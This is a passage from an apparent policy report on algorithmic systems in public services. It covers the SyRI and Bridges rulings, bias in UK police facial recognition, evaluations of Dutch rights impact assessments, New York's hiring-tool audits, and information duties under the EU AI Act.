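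The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the sums were large enough to create a pressing need. The claimants said that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the judges held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective. They ruled against SyRI because its legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on private life.

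The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges saw a risk of discrimination, because the model might link people to fraud for being poor or having a migration background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. A human check for false positives did not satisfy them, since the final selection was secret too. The state's claim that its inspectors had validated the models did not satisfy them either, because neither the legislation nor the state's evidence gave them any insight into the validation.

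A good test result might have helped the state if outsiders had been able to examine it. The judges did not rule out risk profiling as such, and they accepted that other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy. But the state had few such safeguards. It had carried out one DPIA for the legislation as a whole, before current EU data protection law applied, and none for the individual projects, although there had been only five since the legislation took effect. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand.

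In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had also warned that the list of permitted data was so broad that hardly any personal data fell outside it.

According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the state did not appeal, so the judgment is final. The court had declined to make the government publish the risk model or destroy the data it had collected. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

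### Bridges and the live cameras

South Wales Police, unlike the Dutch state in the SyRI case, had made an impact assessment for its disputed use of facial recognition, and the judges examined it closely. From 2017 the force put cameras on vans and poles at large public events, where software compared passing faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. Over about 50 deployments the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. An officer reviewed each possible match before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had scanned his face twice, and he sued with support from the campaign group Liberty.

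Bridges lost at first, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The court held that the rules left the police too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use facial recognition cameras, so the interference with private life had no adequate basis in law.

The force's DPIA failed for the same reason. It explained how the system worked, acknowledged that the right to private life was relevant and concluded that the police would respect it. The judges rejected some of the criticisms of the document. But its conclusion was wrong, so it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or planned for them.

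Bridges also won on equality law, which requires British public authorities to consider how their policies might discriminate. Nobody had shown that the software was biased, and the lower court had counted this in the force's favour. The Court of Appeal said this was the wrong way round, because the police had a duty to find out. They had never tested the software for bias or had anyone else do so. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, which the judges thought might be understandable commercially but did not excuse the police. The judges also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, because people make mistakes in identification too.

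One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and reported no sign of bias. All but about three of the false alerts concerned white people, but whether that indicates bias depends on how many people of each group walked past. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people. If 10,000 of them were not white, three false alerts would mean that the software wrongly flagged them about an eighth as often as white people. If only 500 were not white, it wrongly flagged them about three times as often. The police could not tell which was closer to the truth because they deleted the data of everyone who did not match. This protected privacy but prevented them from measuring bias in the street, so they needed a separate test with volunteers.

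The judges sided with the police on proportionality. Bridges had argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, and the judges replied that a negligible effect does not become weightier because many people experience it. They called the balance a matter of judgement and "not a mathematical one". A benefits office can rely on this ruling less than it might expect, because the judges accepted that a challenge to a general policy could require a wider view, and a FRIA assesses a policy.

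The court issued a declaration and did not ban the technology. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) explain in *Proving algorithmic discrimination* that the case raised the question of whether the government or the affected person must test an algorithm for discrimination. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their software, and published *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* in 2023. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, noted that the Metropolitan Police's live system showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender at match thresholds of 0.6 or above.

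By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The data protection regulator, the ICO, reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police had paused its deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### The police photo search

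British police also search for faces after the event. An officer takes an image from a security camera or a phone and compares it with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm using photos of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images, balanced by ethnicity and gender. In some searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer, which the algorithm should have found. In the others it did not, so anyone returned above the match threshold was a false match.

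| Match threshold | Correct person found | False match, all searches | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, when the woman searched for was not in the database, the algorithm returned somebody else about a hundred times as often for Black women as for white women. At the strictest setting, 0.90, it returned no false matches, but it found the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers and only 87% of those for Black volunteers.

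A false match puts people in the database at risk, because the police may now treat them as suspects. It doesn't harm the woman in the original image, though the people matched to her are usually of the same group. NPL adds that the mix of people the police search for can affect this imbalance more than the algorithm's own bias. No vendor can fix that, because the police decide whom to search for.

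The police knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received NPL's findings in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

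That loss is much steeper than NPL's figures suggest. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most of the false matches and lost fewer than two correct ones per hundred searches. The police may have chosen different thresholds, and street images are often worse than the volunteers' photos, so real suspects would score lower. Some of the lost leads were presumably false. Judging the reversal requires knowing how many, which can't be worked out from the 56% and 14% figures.

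Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would say which threshold is in use. The Home Office says the algorithm finds the correct person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In NPL's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large.

Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. The Home Office pointed to its safeguards, under which a trained user and an investigating officer both review each possible match and look for other evidence. It also asked the police inspectorate to check.

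In November 2026, the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and not evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, relaying the Guardian's coverage). Laboratory experiments on biased hiring advice gave reason to expect such over-reliance. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted, so someone who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

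The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only shortly before the public did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Upgrading the software might have helped sooner. The police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and the manufacturer told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says has settings with no significant differences between groups. It also promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026).

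### Which check could have found what

With hindsight it is possible to sort the failures by the check that could have caught them.

| Failure | Could a model test find it? | Could a rights assessment find it? | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Western applicants more often | Yes | Only as a suspicion | The city's own test |
| Its errors shifted to women and Dutch applicants | Not with the old files | No | Live pilot |
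| The childcare model used nationality | Yes | Yes, from the list of indicators | Regulator's investigation |
| Parents had to repay a whole year's benefit over small gaps | No | Yes | Lawyer, ombudsman, press |
| Nobody outside could check SyRI | No | Yes | Court |
| South Wales Police had too much discretion over the cameras | No | Yes, with good legal advice | Court |
| The force never tested its cameras for bias | A test would have filled the gap | Yes, by asking for the results | Court |
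| The photo search gave unequal false matches | Yes | Only as a suspicion | Commissioned test |
| Some investigators treated matches as evidence | No | As a risk to look into | Inspection |

Each "yes" in the middle columns is optimistic, because it depends on the assessor asking the right question. At South Wales Police, for example, the assessor got the law wrong. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that officials in Rotterdam could have identified the biases in the city's welfare model before using it, by examining its categories and the history behind them. This is plausible for a model that uses nationality or parenthood directly. It would have worked less well in Amsterdam, where the first model was still biased after the developers had removed the obvious categories.

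Only one of the nine failures clearly needed live data to detect, and it was the one that ended Smart Check. Reading or retesting old files would not have shown how the corrected model would handle the applications of summer 2023. A pilot can catch such a failure only if someone measures errors by group while it runs and can end it. Amsterdam measured those errors and ended its pilot.

In the SyRI and Bridges cases, courts issued binding rulings that known omissions were unlawful. The state had openly kept its SyRI model secret, and the police force in Bridges knew that it had not tested its software.

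In four of the five cases, somebody inside or close to the government pointed out a central problem while there was still time to act on it. Amsterdam's Participation Council and the Council of State raised concerns about rights, the tax authority's lawyer reviewed how officials had treated families, and NPL found a problem through a technical test. The organisations overrode or ignored all four warnings, at least for a time. A better method for either kind of check would have changed little in these cases, because the people doing the checks could not stop the system.

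### Systems that nobody reports

These cases cannot show how often either check works. When a benefits model wrongly flags few people and the agency treats them decently, there is no lawsuit, leak or front-page story. Lighthouse Reports admits that earlier reporting, including its own, covered the worst uses of this technology.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a country has 1,000 such systems and 50 of them do serious harm. If journalists or courts examine 40% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest, the public will hear about 20 harmful systems and nine or ten harmless ones. About two thirds of the systems the public hears about will have done serious harm, compared with 5% of all the systems.

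A lack of reported problems is weak evidence of success, though. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias. Neither could have known whether it had a problem. People wrongly flagged by a model seldom learn that one was involved, and poor claimants seldom have a lawyer who could find out.

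Selection also affects which kinds of failure become known. Courts hear about secrecy and missing legal powers because claimants can argue both from published documents. Unequal error rates usually become known only if the organisation tests its own system or opens its data to others, as Amsterdam did. Amsterdam would probably have a better reputation today if it had refused the journalists' request for records.

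## How well are rights assessments done in practice?

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with people who develop or use AI for public benefits, education, policing, recruitment and asylum. None of them assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Evaluators who have read completed assessments found that some were thorough but many had large gaps. It is harder to establish whether even a thorough assessment protects people.

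### What the EU's rights agency found

FRA held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Twenty-six were with providers, deployers or organisations that were both, and the other 12 were with outside experts. It also held small focus groups and short interviews with 18 members of the public.

Most providers and deployers checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. The checks were often informal. One deployer in the asylum field said it was an "unspoken premise" that its system did not compromise the right to asylum. A recruitment software company held quarterly meetings to review the assumptions behind its test data, which it regarded as risk management although it did not call them that.

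The providers and deployers thought of few rights beyond privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Nobody who worked on education systems mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. In public benefits, five of the eight providers and deployers raised bias without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. None named the right to social security, although one mentioned that people might lose income. Connecting that harm to the right would help, because it would lead a lawyer to the rules on when the state may stop a payment.

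Some providers also defined their system's role so narrowly that it seemed to carry no risk. The maker of a tool for detecting asylum seekers' dialects saw no danger to the right to asylum, but later said that the tool's evidence might influence the decision. An expert pointed out that if the tool fails to recognise an applicant's dialect, officials will presume she is lying about where she comes from.

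Checking for problems did not always lead to action. One employer measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but produced no new policy. A provider had not written internal guidelines on rights because too few customers asked about them. Many interviewees relied on human oversight as a safeguard. FRA usually could not establish why interviewees had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had tested it.

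The sample was small, and FRA does not treat it as representative. Even if the agency had chosen the 26 at random, finding none that did structured assessments would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The timing is a more serious limitation, because the FRIA duty did not yet apply, there was no official questionnaire, and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The study therefore describes what organisations do when nobody requires a FRIA. It is a poor basis for predicting how many will comply once the law requires one, but it suggests that many will start with little relevant experience.

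FRA also found that interviewees were more aware of discrimination than those in its 2020 study of the same subject. Several hoped that the AI Act would help them assess risks better.

### Completed assessments in the Netherlands

Dutch public bodies have more experience because their government has promoted the IAMA, a guide to discussing an algorithm's effects on rights, since 2021. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 trials of the guide at organisations including municipalities, the tax authority and the military police. Too few municipalities volunteered at first, so the interior ministry opened the trials to other bodies. The standard format was five hours of discussion among three to twenty people, usually spread over two or three days.

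Participants who had arrived sceptical said afterwards that they were pleasantly surprised. They liked hearing how colleagues from other professions had made their decisions, and one said the discussions had revealed problems the organisation needed to deal with beyond the project. They also found the process slow and some questions unclear. In five hours, participants could often discuss data quality or the algorithm's performance only in the abstract, even though someone needed to check them.

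Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations might treat the IAMA as a box to tick. They also think an unfavourable result should carry more weight than a favourable one. If the discussion concludes that an algorithm affects rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to change or abandon it, but a favourable conclusion does not establish that it should go ahead, because nobody has tested the answers.

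Utrecht University wrote the IAMA, and its staff guided eight of the trials, while a government IT team guided the rest. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a journal article on the trials, discloses that the ministry that promotes the tool paid for the trials. Participants therefore gave their opinions to the people who had just helped them. Their praise may well be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the organisations made better decisions.

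A second study for the same ministry examined the paperwork. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of a Dutch consulting firm, read ten completed IAMAs from five public bodies. Each has 57 questions, and the evaluators judged whether each answer covered what the question asked and gave reasons:

| Part of the IAMA | Questions | Complete | Adequate but brief | Incomplete or missing | Not assessable |
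|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, values and legal basis | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Use and effects | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Fundamental rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Across the four parts, about 170 of the 570 answers were incomplete or missing. Four of the ten documents were of high quality. Their writers named the relevant rights, considered alternatives and argued from the viewpoint of the people affected. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often only a few keywords long.

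In the rights part, the necessity test was the most common weak point, mainly because the organisations had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Three of the ten documents never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, which makes it impossible to judge whether a milder measure would also solve it. Four did not adequately explain the legal basis.

When the form asked about effects on citizens, organisations often described effects on themselves. Several answered a question about how open they could be by writing that they would be very open. On bias, some discussed the quality of their data, but accurate records can still be biased. For example, a benefits office could record every fraud investigation correctly and still have records that make migrants look more suspicious because it investigated them more often.

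The same organisations supplied six privacy assessments, all of reasonable to excellent quality. Even when the privacy assessment was careful, the IAMA on the same algorithm could be hasty. Blijden and colleagues think familiarity explains much of the difference. Privacy staff can consult guidance from the data protection authorities, whereas most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer and only one could afford to hire a specialist. This gives some reason to expect FRIAs to improve as guidance and experience accumulate.

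The evaluators checked whether answers were complete and consistent but could not check whether they were true, so an office could have scored well by fluently describing safeguards that did not exist. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, and five sent documents. Those five may have been the most confident in their work, so the results could be better than those of a typical public body. Utrecht University has since published a new version of the IAMA, which the evaluation does not cover.

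Blijden and colleagues add that a discussion can be useful even when the resulting document is poor. All five organisations said the IAMA had started conversations about ethics that they had rarely or never held before. These conversations benefited the staff who took part, but they are much less useful to a claimant's lawyer or a regulator, who can read only the document.

The timing of an assessment also affects its value. Several organisations had used the IAMA on algorithms already in operation, which some likened to overdue maintenance. The participants had often not been involved in the original decision and could only guess at the reasons for it.

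### Trials in Ukraine and Catalonia

In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry tried HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, with companies whose products included a video analysis platform, a fitness app and a tool for filling in doctors' reports. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise. *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, reports that participants asked for basic training in human rights and more examples of how to judge severity. The Dutch organisations had wanted similar help, so the difficulty probably isn't due to one badly written form.

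Leslie works at a university that helped develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government. They call the trial a blueprint for other countries but do not describe any product that a company changed or withdrew because of it. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes a larger follow-up project, which will produce simpler forms and a prototype that uses AI to help evaluate systems.

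AI could make the forms quicker to complete. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a team that tried AI-generated answers when applying HUDERIA to a tool for predicting diabetes from genetic data. The answers were not thorough or specific enough, and a balanced assessment needed considerable human work. The team could identify the relevant points because its members had already discussed the tool at length. An office that used AI to avoid such discussions would find it much harder to spot what the answers had missed.

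The Catalan cases provide better evidence that an assessment can change a design, such as the universities' decision to show teachers only class totals. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, has tested its method on five real uses and is asking for more to test. Its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among those that have adopted the method.

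Their adoption suggests that public bodies find the method practical. It does not show that students, patients or employees fare better, because the published cases do not include what happened to them afterwards. Someone would have to follow the students to find out whether limiting what teachers could see prevented any unfair treatment.

### Assessments that the law already requires

DPIAs give some idea of how organisations carry out assessments that have been mandatory for several years. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries in early 2025. Few followed an established method closely, and most organisations adapted the assessment to their own procedures. Interviewees felt that assessors neglected the interests of the people whose data was used and rarely weighed one protective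 goal against another. Some also worried that another form under the AI Act would cause "assessment fatigue".

The researchers found interviewees through their own professional networks, so the sample may lean towards people who take the subject seriously. Their account is less favourable than the Dutch evaluators' view of the six privacy assessments. The two are compatible, because an assessor can answer every question on a form well without consulting any claimants.

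Canada's federal departments publish algorithmic impact assessments. The questions are mostly multiple-choice, and for rights and freedoms a department picks a level of impact and briefly explains its choice. The immigration department, for example, placed software that sorts visitor visa applications on the second of four levels. The software can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse one, which is a strong argument for a low level. But applicants it does not find eligible have to wait for an officer, and if that happens more often to some nationalities, the process is unequal even without automated refusals.

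Anyone can make that objection because the assessment is public. Systems without one are harder to find out about. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools, nearly all in the federal government. At the time, departments had published around 20 assessments. Most of the tools may not have needed one, because the rule covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions and exempts many older ones. An outsider would have to examine each tool to tell whether the lack of an assessment broke the rule.

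The Digital Services Act also requires large online platforms to publish their yearly assessments and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The first public reports appeared in late 2024. In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaign organisations, said the reports concentrated on what users post and gave too little attention to the platforms' own design, such as their recommendation systems. The group also found little data on whether the platforms' safeguards worked. A platform could therefore describe hateful posts as a risk to equality and list its moderation rules without disclosing how often its recommendations spread them.

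The network campaigns for stricter regulation, and regulators may have seen more data because platforms can redact confidential material from the public reports. Even so, readers of those reports often cannot verify the platform's rating.

The European Commission has checked one such assessment against other evidence. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products in its 2024 assessment. Temu had relied on general information about the industry, while test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe baby toys and small electronics. This case concerned consumer protection, where regulators can have products bought and tested. They would find it harder to check an assessment of a platform's effects on freedom of expression.

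### New York's hiring-tool law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor mainly compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

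This is a narrow test of outcomes rather than a full rights assessment, but it shows how an organisation that decides for itself whether a duty applies can decide that it does not. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer could rank 5,000 applicants by computer, interview those near the top and conclude that the law does not apply because its recruiters give experience just as much weight.

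In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The compliance rate cannot be calculated from these counts, because an employer without a report may have broken the law, had no automated tool, or used one that the law did not cover. If only 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean that 90% complied. If 300 did, only 6% complied. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

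Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply. The published reports would look the same either way, even though the first explanation would mean the law had succeeded and the second that it had failed.

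The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, so few can complain. Those who tried might not have reached the right department, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

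The two reviews show that low numbers of complaints and recorded violations were poor evidence of compliance, though they do not establish how many employers broke the law. The EU could face a similar problem. FRA found that people working on the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and some thought that one of the AI Act's exemptions covered their system. The Act requires providers that claim an exemption to register the system, which New York does not require of employers. But if a company decides that its software is not AI, the register will have no entry for others to question.

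### Paperwork or better decisions?

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, gives an institutional explanation for these results in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). In his account, the law uses assessments to make organisations consider harm early enough to change a project, and to create records from which regulators and the public can learn. He expects organisations to resist or dilute the first aim. Because they know much more about their technology than a regulator does, the law has to leave them a lot of discretion, and they will tend to use it in ways that fit their existing goals, such as avoiding lawsuits.

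Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US anti-discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague legal duties by creating policies, training and complaints offices. Courts came to treat these as evidence of compliance, even where they did little to reduce discrimination. Similarly, a judge or regulator could take a completed FRIA form as proof that an office had respected its claimants' rights, even if the assessment had done little to protect them.

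In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish the harms people suffer from the "impacts" an assessor records. An impact is a measure chosen to represent a harm, and the choice can favour the organisation. Suppose a benefits office measures the harm of wrong fraud flags by counting payments not restored within 60 days. It could report zero impact even if every wrongly flagged claimant went two months without money. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want affected people to help decide which harms an assessment measures.

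The Dutch evaluation supports this second criticism quite directly. Organisations answered questions about citizens from their own point of view, and discussions of rights sometimes turned quickly to the rights that the algorithm would benefit. Staff may do this without meaning to evade the questions. They know their own procedures best, and if none of them has had a payment stopped, they may not consider that it could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

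Defenders of assessment reply that it changes decisions and leaves a record. It changed decisions about the Catalan dashboard and in Amsterdam, where a council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop age from its fraud model. Both organisations made these changes before using their systems on real cases, when changes are relatively easy to make. These examples show that assessment is not always empty paperwork, but they do not show how often it makes a difference, because organisations that changed nothing have little reason to publish their cases.

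There is stronger evidence that a written record is useful, even when the assessment itself is bad. In the Bridges case, judges could identify the error in South Wales Police's reasoning about facial recognition because the force had written it down. The Commission could compare the risks Temu had stated with the results of its own test purchases. Blijden and colleagues found that organisations skip the necessity test, which they could discover only because the organisations had answered, or failed to answer, a question about it. Selbst accepts much of this argument and thinks that assessments may be worth requiring for the documentation alone, even if many organisations do not take the work seriously.

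A record is useful only if someone outside the organisation reads it and can act on it. FRA (2025) concludes that self-assessment works only with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money and expertise. CECU, the Spanish consumer federation, also wants people to be able to challenge the results of a FRIA, and it wants funding for public participation. Both proposals would help with the problem Metcalf and colleagues describe, because an outsider could ask why the office had chosen 60 days.

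None of these studies compares what happened to people under systems with and without an assessment. Wairimu and colleagues note that even the much older research on privacy assessments has produced contradictory results. A government could run a fairly simple experiment before a duty to carry out assessments takes effect. If 80 municipalities planned to buy similar benefits software, the government could randomly choose 40 to carry out a full assessment with claimants before signing the contract. The rest would follow their normal procedure and do the assessment a year later. The government could then count how many municipalities in each group changed or abandoned the system, how many people they wrongly flagged and how long those people went without money.

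## What is still missing between the model developer and the affected person?

Suppose a developer finds in a test that its language model leaves documents out of summaries more often when a claimant's letter is a translation. A software company builds the model into a tool that summarises files, a benefits office buys the tool, and a caseworker stops a woman's payments because the summary omitted her doctor's letter. The test result can protect her only if the developer tells the software company and the company tells the office. If they don't, she needs some way to find out about it afterwards. EU law places duties on each party, but none of them guarantees that the result reaches the next party.

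### What each party has to pass on

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, licence and training data, but not test results. The developer must record those in a separate file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The software company could argue, probably rightly, that the fault with translated letters is a limitation it needs to know about, but the developer could complete every item in the annex without mentioning the fault.

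The rules are stronger when the model goes into a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the system's provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council named AI models in this rule and made breaches of it punishable by fines. A small software company may still struggle to get a useful agreement. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how large suppliers' contracts can set conditions that the people they affect can hardly negotiate. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, which would help, but they would be voluntary.

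Article 53 exempts developers of free, open models from the documentation duties unless the model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk. Article 25 exempts other open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. Together, the two articles seem to require an agreement between the developer of an open model and every company that uses it in a high-risk system, even companies that downloaded it without contacting the developer.

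The software company then gives the office instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and the measures for human oversight. The company has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and it initially decides when that is.

| Who informs whom | What the Act requires | What an assessor of rights would still need |
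|---|---|---|
| Model developer to system provider | Capabilities, limitations and technical details; for high-risk systems, a written agreement on further help | Test results for tasks like the provider's |
| System provider to deployer | Accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures; results by group "when appropriate" | Error rates for the deployer's own population |
| Deployer to affected person | Notice that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her; an explanation if she asks | How often the system is wrong about people like her, and what the office does about it |

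### Error rates for the office's own claimants

Even complete and honest instructions can mislead an office whose claimants differ from the people in the provider's test. Suppose a fraud-ranking tool finds half of all overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 4% of the others. The provider tested it in a region with many overpayments, and the office works in one with few:

| Per 10,000 claimants | Provider's test region | The office |
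|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 360 | 392 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 42% | 80% |

The tool performs identically in both places. But a caseworker who has read in the manual that most flags are right will trust them too much, because four out of five flags in her office are wrong. The provider cannot calculate the last column without knowing how common overpayments are in the office's area, so the office has to measure it.

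To check for discrimination, the office may also need to know claimants' ethnicity, health or religion, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, added in 2026, allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that the exception could make it normal to use sensitive data in AI. That risk is real, but the lack of such data was part of the reason South Wales Police could not tell whether their cameras were biased. Article 4a is also weak because it expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so an office that prefers not to know can choose not to use the data.

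One way to fill this gap is to design tests from the rights at risk. The office starts with the right to social security, asks how its use of the summaries could lead someone to lose her income, identifies the missing doctor's letter as a possible cause, and tests for it. A single office has too few translated letters to detect the fault, but 40 offices that each prepare 50 files would have 2,000. If the model omits 3% of translated letters, it will omit about 60, compared with about 20 at the normal rate of 1%. At 20 minutes per file, each office would spend about 17 hours preparing them.

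The offices would also have to remove names and other identifying details, and keep the files away from developers, who might otherwise train a model to pass the test. Testing will not help with every right, because some depend on facts that no set of files can establish, such as whether an appeal takes too long.

### Who checks the provider

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's list, including public benefits, hiring and credit, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. According to the amending regulation, the codes for appointing outside assessors currently cover only one type of listed use, biometric systems such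 as facial recognition. Even providers of these systems can often avoid an outside assessor by following official standards.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, develop these standards at the Commission's request. Their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced a standard on quality management in June 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in October. That standard concerns how a provider organises its work, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a tool that wrongly flags too many people.

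The standard on risk management matters more for rights, and it is not finished. Its drafters completed a version in December and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft for comment, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), followed in May. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* notes that the process in the standard covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

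The public has had limited influence on these drafts. In Germany, people could comment on the risk standard from 11 September to 11 November 2026, but DIN, the national standards body, charges from €173.40 for a copy (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2025) also adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards, which lets them skip the final vote and leave comments for the next edition if national members support a draft. If they use it for the risk standard, a claimants' group could make a good objection and still wait years for any change. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process.

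### Can a standard define acceptable risk to a right?

DIN's *AI Risk Management* says the draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting a risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could therefore accept wrongly flagging 1% of correctly paid claimants and another 10%, and both could follow the standard.

A number would be hard to justify, because the harm from a wrong flag depends on what the deployer does next, and the provider may not know that. The decision is also partly about who should bear the consequences of errors. A committee of technical experts has no particular authority to make it, and a court applying the Charter would not have to accept the committee's choice. An article by Ho-Dac, a French law professor, is more hopeful about the Act's combination of product safety and rights. According to its abstract, posted on Legal Theory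 Blog as *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), the article argues that the Act may create a new "human rights risk-based approach" and proposes ways to make it effective.

Even without setting an acceptable level of risk, standards could require providers to count wrong flags per person per year, report them separately for the groups most at risk, and state how uncertain the figures are. Providers would then find it harder to choose a convenient definition of risk. Legislators could add limits for particular uses, such as a ban on stopping payments because of a flag alone, and these limits would have the advantage of being decided by a democratic vote.

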